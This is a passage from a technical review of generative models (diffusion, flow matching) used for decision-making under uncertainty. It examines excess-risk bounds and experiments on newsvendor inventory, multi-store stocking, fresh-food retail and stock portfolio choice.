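For the newsvendor with normal demand, the bound's numerator is about €767,000, so the bound exceeds the largest possible cost, €24,000, until the number of scenarios m exceeds about 1,000. The actual error is much smaller. If the learned distribution is the true one, the expected excess risk from sampling is about €1,310/m, so using 100 scenarios adds about €13 to the expected cost, or 0.8% of the optimal cost.

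The error falls like 1/m in this example because demand has positive density around the best order. Sampling shifts the share of scenarios below a given order by about 1/√m, which moves the chosen order by a similar amount, and the extra expected cost grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best order. Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, show that every rate between 1/m and 1/√m can occur, depending on how demand is spread near the best order.

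The strawberry shop's expected loss can shrink at a rate close to the slow end. At its prices, the best order switches from 20 kg to 100 kg when the coach party's probability passes 20%. With 100 scenarios, the worst case is a learned probability near 23.5%. About a quarter of the time, the scenarios then contain 20 or fewer coach days, and the shop orders 20 kg and loses €14, so the expected loss is about €3. With 10,000 scenarios, the worst case is a probability near 20.3%, and the expected loss is about €0.28. Using a hundred times as many scenarios therefore reduces the worst-case loss by only about a factor of ten.

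Lyu (2024) proves in *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* that no other way of using the draws has a better rate than sample average approximation. According to *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021), fewer than 71 draws bring the expected excess risk for a single order quantity down to 10% of the optimal cost, whatever the demand distribution, for all the price ratios it tabulates.

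### Why the two upper bounds do not rank the methods

The direct method that Hong and colleagues analyse is kernel ridge regression. For each decision z, it takes the costs that z would have had on past days and fits a smooth function of the covariates to them, with a penalty for roughness. The estimated expected cost at a new x is a weighted sum of past costs, and some weights may be negative. Ignoring logarithms and the sampling error, the bounds on average excess risk are:

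- direct: n^(−βh/(2βh + dX));
- generative: n^(−βF/(2βF + dX + dY)).

βF is the smoothness index of the conditional density in the faster TV theorem of Fu and colleagues. βh measures how smoothly the expected cost varies with the covariate and equals the number of derivatives minus dX/2.

With two covariates and both indices equal to 2, halving the direct bound takes 8 times as much data whether there is one outcome or forty, against 11 times and 8.4 million times for the generative bound. The generative exponent is larger only if

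βF/(dX + dY) > βh/dX.

For the generative method to have the advantage, the density would have to be noticeably smoother in the covariate x than the expected cost. This can't happen if the cost does not depend on x, because the expected cost is then an average of fixed costs weighted by the density, and it varies with x at least as smoothly as the density does. It can happen when the cost jumps with x, for instance because a shortage penalty changes at some threshold. A direct method that fits total costs has to learn the jump from data, whereas the generative method applies the known penalty to its scenarios.

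Subtracting dX/2 also affects the comparison. For example, if the density and the expected cost both have three derivatives, and there are two covariates and one outcome, then βF is 3 but βh is 2, and both exponents are 1/3.

Much of the generative method's apparent disadvantage comes from the choice of TV. When the cost is Lipschitz in the outcome, Tang and colleagues' theorem applies through the remark on W1. The bound then has the same form as the direct bound, provided dY is at most 2 + dX/αX.

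Even if both bounds used the same distance and smoothness, they would not show which method is better, because each is only an upper bound on the excess risk. Both proofs bound excess risk by the largest error in the estimated cost and do not use the cost's curvature, so neither exponent can exceed 1/2. When the cost is strongly convex and the model has only a few parameters to estimate, the true excess risk can shrink like 1/n.

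*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) studies models with a fixed number of parameters and smooth problems. Every method's excess risk shrinks like 1/n in this setting, so the paper compares the limiting distributions of n times the excess risk. If the model family contains the true distribution, fitting the model by maximum likelihood and then optimizing beats minimizing the average past cost. If it does not, the order reverses. The bounds for kernel regression and diffusion models do not describe either method's excess risk this precisely.

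### The cost of keeping weights nonnegative

Nearest-neighbour averages and kernel smoothing give past days nonnegative weights, so the estimated cost stays convex and is easy to minimize. But with such weights, worst-case excess risk cannot shrink faster than n^(−4/(dX+4)), however smooth the expected cost is. Hong and colleagues prove this using the cost ½z² − zy, for which the excess risk is half the squared difference between the weighted average of past outcomes and the mean of Y at x.

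Suppose the true mean is ½‖x‖². If the weighted average of the past covariates equals x, the weighted average of ½‖x‖² over them is too high by half their weighted mean squared distance from x, because positive weights cannot cancel the curvature. If the weighted average of the covariates differs from x, the estimate is wrong for at least one of the linear functions x₁, x₂ and so on. A single set of weights can therefore estimate all these functions well only if it puts nearly all its weight on days whose covariates are very close to x.

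But concentrating the weights on few days makes the estimate noisy, with a variance of order 1/k when about k days are used. The k nearest days lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/dX), so the squared bias is of order (k/n)^(4/dX). The variance and squared bias are equal when k = n^(4/(dX+4)), and both are then of order n^(−4/(dX+4)). With 10,000 days and the constants set to 1, k is 464 for two covariates and about 5 for twenty.

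Negative weights remove the obstacle. With one covariate, we can give a total weight of 4/3 to days at distance h on either side of x, and −1/3 to days at distance 2h. The weighted average is then exact for every quadratic function, because the errors from the two distances cancel.

Kernel ridge regression can exploit this, but the bounds prove an advantage only with more than four covariates and enough smoothness. With βh = 2, its upper bound has exponent 2/(dX + 4), half that of the lower bound for nonnegative weights, so the bounds prove no advantage. With twenty covariates, βh must exceed 5 for kernel ridge regression, and βF must exceed 5.25 for the diffusion model with one outcome. The hard examples in the lower bound's proof have outcomes with only two possible values at each x, which the diffusion theorems exclude, but smooth densities with similar means would work equally well. *On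 the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) describes how, with a given kernel, smoothness in the target beyond a certain level no longer speeds up kernel ridge regression.

### Simulated newsvendor problems

In Hong and colleagues' first experiment, each unsold unit costs 90 and each unit of unmet demand costs between 30 and 120. This shortage penalty has 11 levels and jumps between them as the covariates change. Demand is a mixture of low, regular and high states, with negative values set to zero. The covariates smoothly change the average demand, probabilities and spread of the three states.

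The experiments use 800 to 30,000 training pairs with 3 to 100 covariates, and test each setting on 100 new covariate values in 30 replications. The score is 0 for an order that ignores the covariates and 1 for the best order under the true distribution.

Four direct methods serve as baselines for the diffusion model: nearest neighbours, kernel smoothing, kernel ridge regression, and clipped kernel ridge regression, which sets negative weights to zero. Each method has two versions. The first fits past total costs, including the jumps in the penalty. The second fits the expected surplus and shortage separately and then applies the known penalty, so it only has to estimate smooth functions. The table shows in how many of the seven covariate dimensions the diffusion model scored higher than the best direct method.

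| Training pairs | Against methods that fit total costs | Against methods that use the known penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 2,000 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 5,000 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 10,000 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20,000 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 30,000 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The diffusion model did worse than other methods mostly in problems with few covariates. With 800 pairs and three covariates, it scored 0.80, against 0.94 for kernel ridge regression fitted to total costs. With 60 or 100 covariates, it had the best score at every sample size. Some scores are nearly tied, such as 0.7672 and 0.7670, and the tables do not show how much scores varied between replications.

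The diffusion model's lead at 30,000 pairs may partly reflect the use of an approximation for its main competitor, kernel ridge regression. From 10,000 pairs upwards, the experiments replace the exact regression with the Nyström method to save computation, and some of its scores then fall as data are added. With 40 covariates and the known penalty, for example, the score falls from 0.82 at 20,000 pairs to 0.74 at 30,000. At 5,000 pairs, where the regression is exact, kernel ridge regression with the known penalty beat the diffusion model in four of the seven dimensions.

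The results show the predicted limit on methods with nonnegative weights. With 2,000 pairs and the known penalty, going from 3 to 100 covariates cuts the nearest-neighbour score from 0.85 to 0.23 and the clipped regression score from 0.93 to 0.17. The score falls less for unclipped kernel ridge regression, from 0.94 to 0.63, and for the diffusion model, from 0.84 to 0.77.

A smoother target helps less consistently. With 5,000 pairs and 40 covariates, using the known penalty raises the regression's score from 0.64 to 0.80, just above the diffusion model's 0.79. With 30,000 pairs and ten covariates, it lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.81.

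The diffusion model improved relative to its rivals as n grew, but this does not follow from the two exponents. When the direct methods use the known penalty, both targets are smooth, and for equal smoothness the direct exponent is larger. If the bounds were tight, the direct methods would have improved relative to the diffusion model as n grew.

The experiment also breaks several assumptions of the theorems. Some covariates are normal or lognormal, whereas the regression theorem assumes they are roughly uniform on a bounded cube. The jumps in the penalty rule out any positive βh for methods that fit total costs. Demand is exactly zero with positive probability, so it has no density and the TV rates for diffusion models do not apply. The paper does not state the number of scenarios m, so we cannot separate sampling error from model error in the results.

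A direct method with 10,000 pairs takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per decision, while the diffusion model takes 0.8 to 2.8 seconds because it has to generate scenarios for each new covariate value.

### Stocking several stores

In the second experiment, a retailer places stock in up to 15 stores before demand is known and can transfer it between stores afterwards. Placing a unit costs 2, transferring it costs 1, and a missing unit costs 10. All settings use 10,000 pairs and ten covariates.

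With nonnegative weights, one linear program can choose the initial stock and every scenario's transfers together. This does not work when a scenario has a negative weight, because a higher cost there lowers the weighted total, so the program would pick the most wasteful transfers. Hong and colleagues therefore solve the regression version by repeated approximation, which may not find the best decision.

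The diffusion model scores between 0.91 and 0.93 at every number of stores. Kernel ridge regression scores between 0.65 and 0.70, and its clipped version between 0.42 and 0.65. With 15 stores, a decision takes 181 seconds with the diffusion model, 273 with kernel ridge regression and 23 with the clipped version. Nearest neighbours take 4 seconds and score 0.54.

Based on the TV exponent, we would expect the diffusion model to get worse with more stores, since for βF = 2 the exponent falls from 2/15 with one store to 2/29 with fifteen. The model's performance shows no such decline. The W1 rate fits this result better, because with ten covariates and αX = 1 it does not depend on the number of outcomes up to twelve. This evidence is only suggestive, because the demand again has no density and we cannot estimate a rate from a single sample size.

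### Fresh food in 50 stores

In their third experiment, Hong and colleagues use sales records from Dingdong Fresh, a Chinese grocery retailer. The data cover one perishable product in 50 stores across 11 cities over 777 days, from June 2023 to July 2025. The 51 covariates describe location, calendar, promotions, discounts, weather and the previous 14 days of demand. The researchers train the models on data up to March 2025 and test them on 98 days from mid-April to July.

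In about 20% of the records the store ran out of stock, so sales may understate demand. A procedure from *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a paper that introduced a related dataset, reconstructs the missing demand. The true costs are unknown, so the experiment sets the cost of an unsold unit to 1. It sets the cost of a missing unit to 4 at full price, and this cost falls to 0 at a discount of 30% or more.

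The diffusion model here is TabCSDI, which handles both categorical and numerical covariates. The direct methods now include a random forest. The table gives each method's average cost on the test days, divided by the cost of an order that ignores the covariates, so lower is better.

| Stores pooled | Training pairs | Diffusion model | Best direct method | Time, diffusion | Time, best direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
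| 1 | 643 | 0.83 | 0.41 (random forest) | 1.0 s | 0.01 s |
| 11 | 7,073 | 0.48 | 0.51 (random forest) | 7.1 s | 0.10 s |
| 50 | 32,150 | 0.50 | 0.55 (kernel ridge regression) | 18.1 s | 0.03 s |

With a single store, the diffusion model's cost was about twice that of the random forest, and even nearest neighbours did better, at 0.73. With 50 stores, the diffusion model's cost was 9% below that of the best direct method. A store that orders once a day can wait 18 seconds, but the delay would matter for decisions made in quick succession.

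The switch resembles the one in the simulations, though more data may not be the only reason for it. Pooling also mixes stores with different customers, and each row divides by a different baseline, so the fall from 0.83 to 0.48 does not measure how much the diffusion model improved. The 32,150 pairs are also not independent, because stores in the same city share weather and holidays, and each day's demand helps form the next day's covariates.

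The theorems assume that the covariates have a density, but most of the covariates here are yes-or-no indicators, which do not. The lower bound also does not cover the random forest, because its weights depend on past outcomes. The test scores use reconstructed demand, so a method scores better in part by predicting the values the reconstruction would fill in, which may differ from what customers wanted when shelves were empty.

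## Portfolio choice and a bound in Wasserstein-2 distance

A bound on W1 is enough for an inventory cost with bounded slope, but many investors also penalize variance, which W1 does not control. *Factor-Based Conditional Diffusion Model for Contextual Portfolio Optimization* (Gao, He and He, 2026) uses a conditional diffusion model to choose portfolios of Chinese shares and bounds the excess risk in terms of W2.

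### The model and the decision

The outcome Y is the vector of next-day returns on 118 stocks in the CSI 300 index, so dY = 118. The covariate X contains 208 factors for each stock, such as moving averages of its price and its recent variance, or 24,544 numbers a day. The training data cover January 2017 to December 2023, about 1,700 trading days, and the test data cover January 2024 to April 2025, about 300 trading days.

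The network is a transformer that treats each stock as a token. It applies the same weights to each stock and its factors, and its attention layers let the stocks influence one another. Each training day therefore gives 118 examples of how factors relate to returns, but only one of how all the stocks move together.

Every day the model generates 500, 1,000 or 2,000 scenarios, and an optimizer chooses the share z of wealth to hold in each stock. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The investor maximizes one of two objectives, both conditional on that day's factors:

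- mean–variance: E[z·Y] − (γ/2) · Var(z·Y);
- mean–CVaR: E[z·Y] − (Γ/2) · CVaR(−z·Y).

CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases. At β = 0.95 with 1,000 scenarios, it is the average of the 50 largest losses. Gao and colleagues set γ = 100 and Γ = 1. A portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1% then has a variance penalty of 0.5% a day, about five times a typical daily return of 0.1%.

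### Why variance needs W2

Suppose the true return is always 0, and the model's distribution puts probability 1/k² on a return of k and the rest on 0. W1 is 1/k, which vanishes as k grows, but the model's variance approaches 1. W2 is 1 for every k, so it reflects the error in variance.

The standard deviations of a portfolio's return under two distributions differ by at most W2. The variances differ by that gap times the sum of the standard deviations, so a bound on variance also needs a limit on the size of returns. Gao and colleagues assume that E‖Y‖² is at most M under both the true and the learned distribution, for every x. Each stock's mean return is then off by at most W2, and each covariance by at most 4√M · W2. Trading fees depend only on the decision, so they cancel, and the three-bracket argument gives

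E[mean–variance gap] ≤ 2(1 + 2γ√M) · E[W2],

where the gap is the excess risk and the expectations average over covariates.

For CVaR, the worst case puts all the misplaced probability in the 5% tail. The root mean squared distance within the tail is then W2/√0.05, or about 4.5 · W2. The bound becomes

E[mean–CVaR gap] ≤ 2(1 + Γ/(2√(1−β))) · E[W2].

The change in CVaR can also be bounded with W1, and *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) lists CVaR among the risk measures for which this holds. The same tail argument gives a distance of at most W1/0.05, and at these settings the gap is at most 22 · W1, compared with 6.5 · W2. The W2 version is tighter when the error is a shift of the whole distribution, because W1 and W2 are then equal. The W1 version can use the W1 rates for diffusion models directly, if returns are bounded and meet the other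 conditions.

### The constants at realistic scale

Suppose each stock has a daily volatility of 2%. M is the sum of the squared returns of all 118 stocks, so it is about 118 × 0.02² = 0.047, and √M is 0.217. The mean–variance constant is then 2(1 + 2 × 100 × 0.217) ≈ 89. The bound falls below 0.1% only if W2 is under 0.0011%. A typical vector of 118 returns has length 21.7%, so the model would have to be accurate to about one part in 19,000.

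Much of this constant is avoidable. Jiang, Zhang and Zou (2026), in *Extremal Mean-Variance Functionals over Wasserstein Balls*, solve for the worst mean–variance value within a given W2 distance. They use the fact that the squared change in the mean plus the squared change in the standard deviation is at most W2². For a portfolio with standard deviation σ, the objective therefore changes by at most

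√(1 + γ²σ²) · W2 + (γ/2) · W2².

With σ = 1.1%, roughly the value for the diffusion portfolios in the test, the multiplier is 1.49. Adding it once for the chosen portfolio and once for the best one gives about 3.0 instead of 89.

The case where only the 118 average returns are unknown, and they do not depend on the factors, gives a sense of what W2 is achievable. Estimating these averages from 1,700 days of data gives each a standard error of 0.049%. The error vector then has a typical length of 0.53%, which is the W2 distance between the estimated and true distributions.

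| Bound | Multiplier of W2 | W2 at which the bound is 0.1% | Bound at W2 = 0.53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–variance, Gao and colleagues | 89 | 0.0011% | 47% |
| Mean–variance, from Jiang and colleagues | 3.0, plus a small W2² term | 0.033% | 1.8% |
| Mean–CVaR, Gao and colleagues | 6.5 | 0.015% | 3.4% |

The actual loss in this example is much smaller than the W2 bounds. The quadratic argument for strongly convex costs, with risk measured by the covariance matrix, limits the average mean–variance gap to 118/(2 × 100 × 1,700), or 0.035% a day. The W2 bounds are larger because they allow the whole error vector to point in the same direction as the portfolio, and because they grow linearly with the error, although its effect on the loss is quadratic.

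### The twelfth root

Gao and colleagues also bound W2 itself. Let N be the number of denoising steps, and η1 and ηN the variances of the noise added in the first and last steps of the forward process. Their third theorem is

E[W2] ≤ C · M3^(1/3) · [ e^(−N(η1+ηN)/2) · (M3^(2/3) + dY) + (M3^(2/3) + dY + dY·Lu)/N + ε²/(1 − e^(−η1)) ]^(1/12).

M3 bounds the third absolute moment of the true and generated returns, Lu is the Lipschitz constant of the score of the unpredictable part of returns, and ε² is an upper limit on the noise-prediction loss. The terms in the bracket come from the normal starting distribution, the finite number of steps and the imperfect network. The paper does not state a value for the constant C. To halve the bound, the bracket must shrink by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096.

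The exponent is small because the proof converts a KL bound into a W2 bound in several steps. It starts from a KL bound in *Generating solution paths of Markovian stochastic differential equations using diffusion models* (2025) that is proportional to the bracket. Passing from KL to total variation takes a square root. For returns within a radius B, W2 is at most of order B times the square root of total variation, which brings the exponent to 1/4. Returns beyond B add an error of order √(M3/B). A larger B reduces this tail error but increases the error from returns within B, and the best choice of B gives an exponent of 1/12.

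With q finite moments, the exponent is (q−2)/(4q). For q = 4 the exponent is 1/8, so the bracketed term must shrink by a factor of 256 to halve the bound. For q = 2.5 it is 1/20, and the term must shrink by a factor of about a million. Talagrand's inequality would bound W2 directly in terms of KL, with exponent 1/2, but it requires the generated returns to have very thin tails, and Gao and colleagues chose not to impose that condition on the network.

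The bound would not be useful even with a perfect network. With 2% volatility and independent normal shocks, Lu is 1/0.02² = 2,500. If C is 1 and the error from starting at a normal distribution is negligible, the bound would guarantee a W2 distance of 0.0011% only with about 10⁵⁷ denoising steps.

### A loss that cannot reach zero

The theorem assumes that the expected noise-prediction loss is at most ε² for a small ε. This loss is the score matching loss multiplied by the noise variance at each step, and even the true score cannot bring it to zero unless all the data lie at a single point. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, give the lowest possible loss in closed form as an average conditional variance, which does not depend on the network.

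Gao and colleagues also assume that returns have a positive density everywhere, which rules out returns concentrated at a single point. So for any given market, ε has a minimum above zero. With independent normal returns of 2% volatility and the paper's example schedule (1,000 steps, with noise variances rising from 0.0001 to 0.02), this minimum loss is about 0.0065 per stock, or 0.77 for all 118. Dividing by 1 − e^(−0.0001) multiplies this by 10,000, so the third term in the bracket is at least 7,700. If the returns are first rescaled to a volatility of 1, the term is at least 326,000.

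Unless the unknown constant in the KL bound is below about two millionths, the theorem's bound is then larger than 2 · M3^(1/3). This makes it uninformative, because any two distributions with third moments of at most M3 are within that distance of each other in W2.

The floor appears in the paper's appendix. The proof expresses the denoising loss as the score error plus a constant that does not depend on the network, citing work by Zhang, Newbury and colleagues (2025), now titled *Heteroscedasticity of Denoising Score Matching with Generalised Smooth Noise*. Gao and colleagues then drop the constant, which is valid because it only weakens the inequality.

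The theorem is better stated with the floor subtracted from the loss, as Zhu does. It still holds if ε² bounds only the excess of the loss over its floor, and the third term then vanishes for a perfect network. However, the training loss no longer determines ε. Xu and colleagues estimate the floor from data, but that fails here because no two days share the same factors, so a model that memorizes the returns has zero training loss.

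### Results with and without trading fees

Gao and colleagues compare the diffusion model with averages and covariances from past returns, a shrinkage version of these estimates, equal weights, and DCC-GARCH, a standard model of changing volatilities and correlations. Buying costs 0.075% of the amount traded and selling costs 0.125%. The table gives daily Sharpe ratios (mean return divided by its standard deviation) in three settings: without fees, with fees deducted afterwards, and with fees included in the daily optimization.

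| Method | Mean–variance: no fees | Fees deducted | Fees optimized | Mean–CVaR: no fees | Fees deducted | Fees optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 500 scenarios | 0.099 | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| Diffusion, 2,000 scenarios | 0.092 | 0.073 | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.042 | 0.096 |
| Past returns | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| DCC-GARCH | 0.092 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
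| Equal weights | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Fees wipe out the diffusion model's advantage if the optimizer ignores them. With 500 scenarios, the mean–variance portfolio loses 0.058% a day to fees, so it replaces about 29% of its holdings daily. The mean–CVaR portfolio replaces about 57%. Part of this trading responds to sampling noise. The standard error of a stock's mean return is about 0.09%, nearly as large as a typical daily return, and CVaR depends on only the worst 25 of the 500 scenarios. Including fees in the objective discourages such trades, and the number of scenarios then hardly matters.

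The theorems don't cover any of this. They assume that the optimizer uses the whole learned distribution, so they have no term for the error from using finitely many scenarios. They also treat each day separately, although today's trades determine tomorrow's starting position.

The theorems bound the loss in the investor's objective, and the diffusion portfolios do worse than those from past returns on that objective, reversing the ranking. We can estimate the objective from the reported means and standard deviations. With fees optimized, the diffusion portfolio with 2,000 scenarios scores 0.102% − 0.616% = −0.51% a day, and the portfolio from past returns scores 0.072% − 0.469% = −0.40%. For mean–CVaR, the scores are about −1.19% for diffusion and −1.06% for past returns. The diffusion portfolios earned more per unit of risk but took more risk than γ = 100 justifies, perhaps because the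 model understates risk or exaggerates the differences between stocks' expected returns. The estimate is rough because the variance over the whole test period includes day-to-day changes in expected return, which the objective does not penalize. Those changes would need a standard deviation of about half a percentage point to close the mean–variance gap.

The differences in return are also small relative to sampling error. Over 300 days, a portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1.1% has a standard error of about 0.06% in its mean return, and the diffusion model's mean return is 0.025% higher than the shrinkage estimator's. However, the ranking by Sharpe ratio stayed the same when Gao and colleagues halved γ and Γ.

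The number of factors enters the third theorem only through its constants. Bagchi, Tesfaye and Shastri (2026) varied it in *Factor Dimensionality and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Diffusion Portfolio Models*, applying the same method to 200 US stocks with 150 months of data. With one factor per stock, the portfolio was spread widely and did not beat simple benchmarks. The model began to beat them at 18 factors and still did at 170. With 350 factors, it put large, unstable weights on a few stocks and fell behind again. Bagchi and colleagues compared the factor counts on the test months, so an investor choosing the number in advance might do worse.

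## Training for the decision, or guarding it against Wasserstein error

A W1 bound applies to every cost function up to a given slope, so it includes errors that don't affect the decision. In the newsvendor example, a model could be wrong about how demand is distributed far above the best order and have a large W1 error but no excess risk. One can train the model for the decision it will serve, or keep the model and choose a decision that performs well under every distribution within some distance of the learned one.

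### A discrepancy defined by the costs

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Weighted Flow Matching for Contextual Stochastic Optimization*, measure the error at x by the decision discrepancy

d(P, P̂) = the largest |h(z) − ĥ(z)| over all feasible decisions z.

The three-bracket argument bounds the excess risk by 2d. If the cost is L-Lipschitz in the outcome, d is at most L·W1, so this bound is never worse than the W1 bound. When the newsvendor's model has a mean of 103 instead of 100, the largest difference in expected cost is d = €360, at an order of zero, and the bound is again €720. If the seller considers only orders between 100 and 110, d is about €64 and the bound falls to about €128, compared with an actual excess risk of €18.

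To make d small, they change the least-squares loss that trains a flow model. Their method multiplies each pair's squared error by

w(Y) = 1 + κ·‖∇c(z₀; x, Y)‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the outcome, z₀ is a reference decision from a simpler method, and κ sets the strength of the weighting. Suppose an investor minimizes the expected loss plus twice the CVaR at the 95% level. In the worst 5% of cases, the cost responds to returns 1 + 2/0.05 = 41 times as strongly as in the others. With five equal holdings and κ = 0.01, a day in the tail has a weight of 4.4 and any other day has a weight of 1.002.

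**Where the weight comes from.** Fix a decision z, and let φ(t, y) be the cost of the outcome that the true flow reaches from position y at time t. An error in the fitted velocity v̂ shifts a run slightly, and the gradient of φ gives the effect of that shift on the final cost. Adding up these effects along the runs Ŷ(t) of the fitted flow gives

ĥ(z) − h(z) = ∫ E[∇φ(t, Ŷ(t)) · (v̂ − v)] dt.

The ideal weight on a squared velocity error is therefore the largest value of ‖∇φ‖² over all decisions, which is too hard to compute during training. The gradient of φ depends on both the slope of the cost at the end of the run and how much the flow stretches distances before then. The weight w includes the slope but omits the stretching. Xie and colleagues assume that, at each position, the ideal weight is at most a constant times the average of w. A flow that stretches distances about 600-fold, as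 between two well-separated peaks, can multiply their bound on excess risk by the same factor.

Giving a pair a weight of 3 is like including it three times in the data. The weighted loss therefore tilts the learned distribution, making its density proportional to w(y)·p(y|x) instead of p(y|x), even with unlimited data and an unrestricted network. For the newsvendor with the true best order as reference, the squared slopes are 120² above 103.6 units and 90² below. If κ is large, the model learns that demand falls below 103.6 with probability 43%, when the true probability is 57%. The seller then orders 109.3 units and loses about €65, or 4% of the optimal cost. Ordinary flow matching would cause no loss here. The seller could undo the tilt by weighting each generated scenario by 1/w, but the published algorithm weights all scenarios equally.

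The regret theorem contains both effects:

E[excess risk] ≤ 2·E√(2C·(weighted fitting error + tilting bias)).

The constant C also grows if the fitted flow visits positions that are rare in training.

Weighting can help when the network is too small to be accurate everywhere. Suppose 1% of positions are critical for the decision. One network is exact there and has a squared error of 0.02 elsewhere, while another has a squared error of 1 there and is exact elsewhere. Their unweighted losses are 0.0198 and 0.01, so training selects the second network, which fails at the critical positions. Weighting those positions by a factor of more than 1.98 reverses the choice. Xie and colleagues use this example to prove a separation. It assigns weights to positions instead of outcomes, so it has no tilt.

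They also derive a rate of n^(−1/4) for the excess risk, assuming the network class has bounded complexity and an approximation error that vanishes fast enough. The derivation lets κ shrink like n^(−1/4), but setting κ to zero gives the same rate, so the theorem shows no advantage for weighting in large samples.

In the experiments, which all use CVaR, weighting lowered the excess risk by 2.6% to 4.4% on simulated portfolios, 10% on portfolios of ten US industries, and 4% on an allocation of traffic resources. The appendix lists a single step for solving the flow's equation. The starting point Z is noise that carries no information about the outcome Y, so the exact velocity there, the average of Y − Z, is E[Y|x] − Z. One full step therefore lands on E[Y|x] from every starting point. With this setting, an accurate ordinary flow would generate 512 copies of the mean, and an accurate weighted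 flow would generate 512 copies of a weighted mean. If the reported results used this setting, they do not test how well either model learns a distribution.

### Adding an optimization loss to a diffusion model

Sun and Liu train a diffusion model on the sum of three losses: the usual noise-prediction loss, the squared error of the reconstructed outcome, and an optimization loss. Let F(y) be the lowest possible cost if the outcome y were known in advance. The optimization loss is the average of

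(F(Y) − F(Ỹ))²,

where Ỹ is the model's reconstruction of Y from its noised version. Training can differentiate this loss because the derivative of F is the derivative of the cost at the best decision.

This loss compares optimal costs, and two outcomes can have the same optimal cost but different best decisions. In the newsvendor problem, a seller who knows demand in advance will order exactly that amount and incur no cost, so F is zero for every outcome and the loss provides no training signal. If each unit also has a purchase price, F is proportional to demand, and the loss duplicates the reconstruction loss.

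Their sample-complexity theorem covers a different procedure, in which training minimizes the average cost of the model's decision on the n observed outcomes. With high probability, the excess risk is at most a term of order n^(−1/2) plus the excess risk of the best decision that any model in the class can induce. For a GAN trained on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrized variant of KL, they obtain a rate of n^(−1/4) by converting the divergence into total variation distance and then into W1. Halving the term that depends on n therefore takes 16 times as much data for the GAN, compared with four times for the first procedure.

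The difference arises because one model is trained to minimize decision cost and the other to minimize a divergence. Sun and Liu acknowledge that a GAN or an autoregressive model trained in the same way could attain the guarantee. They prefer diffusion because its training is stable and differentiable. The proof uses the generator only to produce decisions. It has no covariate, so under standard conditions a seller who minimizes the average past cost has a bound of the same order without a generator.

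The GAN bound also includes the divergence between the n data points and the closest generator in the class. For any generator with a density, this divergence equals its maximum, ln 2, so the stated condition for a small excess risk cannot hold.

**Realizability.** The n^(−1/2) rate applies to the whole excess risk only if some model in the class induces the best decision. Sun and Liu support this assumption by noting that the true score reproduces the data distribution exactly and that a large enough network can approximate any score. However, the theorem also requires the class's complexity to stay bounded as n grows, which limits the network's size. The slower rates for diffusion models come from balancing approximation error against complexity. Realizability for a single decision is a much weaker condition than learning the distribution, since a generator that always returns 103.6 induces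 the newsvendor's best order.

Sun and Liu test their model on two years of wind, solar and electricity demand data from the central United States. Removing the optimization loss raised a composite error score in all 16 classes of conditions. The score averages errors in the mean, the covariance, the line overloads and the cost of a fixed decision. It does not include the excess risk of decisions based on the generated scenarios.

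### Training directly on decision cost, and reusing the model

*Diffusion-DFL* (Zhao, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) trains a conditional diffusion model to minimize the realized cost of decisions based on its scenarios. For each training pair, the model generates scenarios, an optimizer picks the decision with the lowest average cost over them, and the procedure measures the cost of that decision under the observed outcome. The gradient passes through the optimality conditions of the decision problem to the scenarios, and then to the network.

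One version holds the random draws fixed and differentiates through every sampling step, which takes about 61 GB of memory. Another needs only the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights, and approximates it with the gradient of the ordinary training loss. This version uses 0.8 GB with 10 scenarios and 3.5 GB with 50, and its decisions are almost as good. The approximation is accurate when the model's reverse process is close to the true one.

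The table shows the results for scheduling 24 hours of electricity generation, with separate penalties for shortage and excess.

| Model | Training target | Forecast error (RMSE) | Decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | accuracy | 0.117 | 5.58 |
| Normal distribution | decision cost | 4.525 | 3.72 |
| Diffusion | accuracy | 0.147 | 7.90 |
| Diffusion, full differentiation | decision cost | 3.141 | 3.15 |
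| Diffusion, cheaper gradient | decision cost | 2.893 | 3.17 |

Decision training cut the diffusion model's cost by 60%, but its forecast error grew about twentyfold. The paper also reports an average portfolio return of about 4% for the decision-trained model, compared with 0.13% for a diffusion model trained for accuracy. The portfolios cover one day, and a daily return of 4% would multiply wealth more than 10,000 times in a year, so the 4% figure is probably an error or in a different unit.

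The larger forecast error matters if someone with different costs wants to use the model. Decision training does not distinguish between distributions that lead to the same decision. For the newsvendor, a model that puts all its probability on 103.6 units is as good as the true distribution. If a second seller faces the same demand but pays €90 for a missing unit and €120 for an unsold one, the best order is 96.4 units, but the model still recommends 103.6, at an excess risk of about €108. A bound on W1 would cover both sellers, whereas a guarantee for decision training covers only the cost used in training. Hong and colleagues argue for learning the distribution because several teams can share one set of scenarios, but this argument does not apply to a model trained for one decision. The weighted and mixed losses are a compromise, because they keep a term for ordinary accuracy.

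### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

Robust optimization leaves the learned distribution P̂ unchanged and considers every distribution Q within W1 distance r of it. The robust decision minimizes the largest expected cost over this ball. The dual form of W1 gives, for every decision z,

largest expected cost of z over the ball ≤ ĥ(z) + r · Lip(c(z; x, ·)).

If outcomes are unbounded and the cost keeps its steepest slope indefinitely in some direction, the worst-case expected cost equals the ordinary expected cost plus a penalty on the cost's slope, because an adversary can move a tiny amount of probability very far.

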